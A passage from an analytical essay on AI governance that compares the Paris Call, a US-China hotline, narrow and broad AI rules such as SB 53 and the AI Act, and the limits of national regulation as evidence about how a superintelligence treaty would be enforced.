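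On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

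To meet that deadline, governments would have to move faster than the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol, who took two years to get from a general convention to binding limits. But the ozone negotiators had the support of the United States. So far, the statements with the most signatures commit their signatories to the least, and the two countries that matter most have not joined the Paris Call.

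The hotline between the United States and China deserves more attention. The White House announced it in the same month Trump rejected an international scheme, so his government evidently objects less to a narrow arrangement with one rival than to a general one. A hotline limits nothing, but it belongs to the early stages of the path Scher and colleagues sketch towards a full treaty.

Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. He wants countries to act without waiting for a global agreement. Each would license AI developers, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, forbid AI from improving itself, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. The threat of losing customers also helped bring countries into the Montreal Protocol. A large market such as the European Union might use that threat to influence American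 companies, but it would have little influence over a secret government project, which has no customers.

### Narrow rules or broad ones

Supporters of narrow rules can point to how quickly they are adopted. Six competitors agreed on the White House accord in 17 days, and California passed SB 53 in nine months, while the AI Act took more than three years. A narrow rule also gives most industries no reason to object. The European rules on high-risk uses affect hospitals and recruitment firms, but a rule for training runs above 10^26 FLOP would not.

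A narrow rule can also be easier to test. Inspectors can check whether a training run exceeded a numerical limit, but lawyers can argue for years about whether a recruitment tool is high-risk. In his June essay, Amodei proposes limiting the power to block models to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wants safeguards against favouritism. A short list of permitted reasons would make it harder for a government to block a model because it disliked the company, which is a serious concern after the unexplained rules of June.

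However, a list of four risks can miss a fifth. Lawmakers writing such a list in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently as agents, might well have left out automated research, which now worries Amodei as much as anything. Broad rules also address harms that already affect people, such as biased hiring by AI systems, whether or not anyone ever builds superintelligence. They can also attract allies, because parents worried about chatbots and workers worried about their jobs greatly outnumber the people who follow arguments about training compute.

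Accommodating those allies can weaken a treaty. The pandemic treaty shows how negotiators can give every side something without binding anyone to very much. It may be better to address the other harms in separate laws. Mowshowitz would accept a single federal standard for matters such as deepfakes, content labels and child safety, but would let the states go further than Congress on frontier models. Amodei also treats jobs, civil liberties and public safety as separate problems with separate remedies.

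Part of the disagreement comes from using "broad" to mean both covering many harms and covering many routes to one harm. In the earlier fault tree, leaving out rules on hiring or deepfakes opens no route to superintelligence, but failing to cover non-members, or research if the treaty is long, does. The evidence on speed and objections therefore supports leaving other harms out of a superintelligence treaty, but it doesn't support cutting chip inspections to shorten the text.

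A narrow ban on dangerous uses has the opposite fault, because it leaves out nearly every route to superintelligence. ABC News reports that Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest is a ban on uses such as making biological weapons, followed by joint testing of models before release, and then a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compares the speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which left each side with its deterrent. Only the speed limit, the hardest of the three to agree on, would restrict the pace of general progress.

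### Why national rules are weak evidence about a treaty

A government can search a company's offices, fine it or imprison its managers, but nobody can do this to the United States or China. Anthropic withdrew its models in June because the Commerce Department had legal power over it, and a treaty council would have no such power over the Commerce Department. The speed of the American action is therefore good evidence that the United States could carry out a treaty at home, but it gives almost no reason to think the country would obey one when it preferred not to.

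Trust is also an easier problem for national rules than for a treaty. If California imposes a duty on Anthropic and OpenAI, each can expect the state to enforce it against the other. An American president who stopped a training run would need some other reason to believe that China had stopped too.

Good compliance with the present rules would, in any case, be little evidence that a company would give up a model worth billions of dollars. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans, but the leading companies were already doing so before it passed, and Anthropic helped to pass it. Downs and colleagues warn that compliance can be high because the rules require little more than what the parties would have done anyway.

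The rules are more useful as preparation for a treaty. The draft treaties all need national authorities to carry them out, so a country that already collects incident reports, protects whistleblowers and can order a model off the market would have less to build. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could also help show what inspectors would need to see. But Anthropic invited them, while a treaty inspector would be working for a rival government, at a company that might not want to be inspected.
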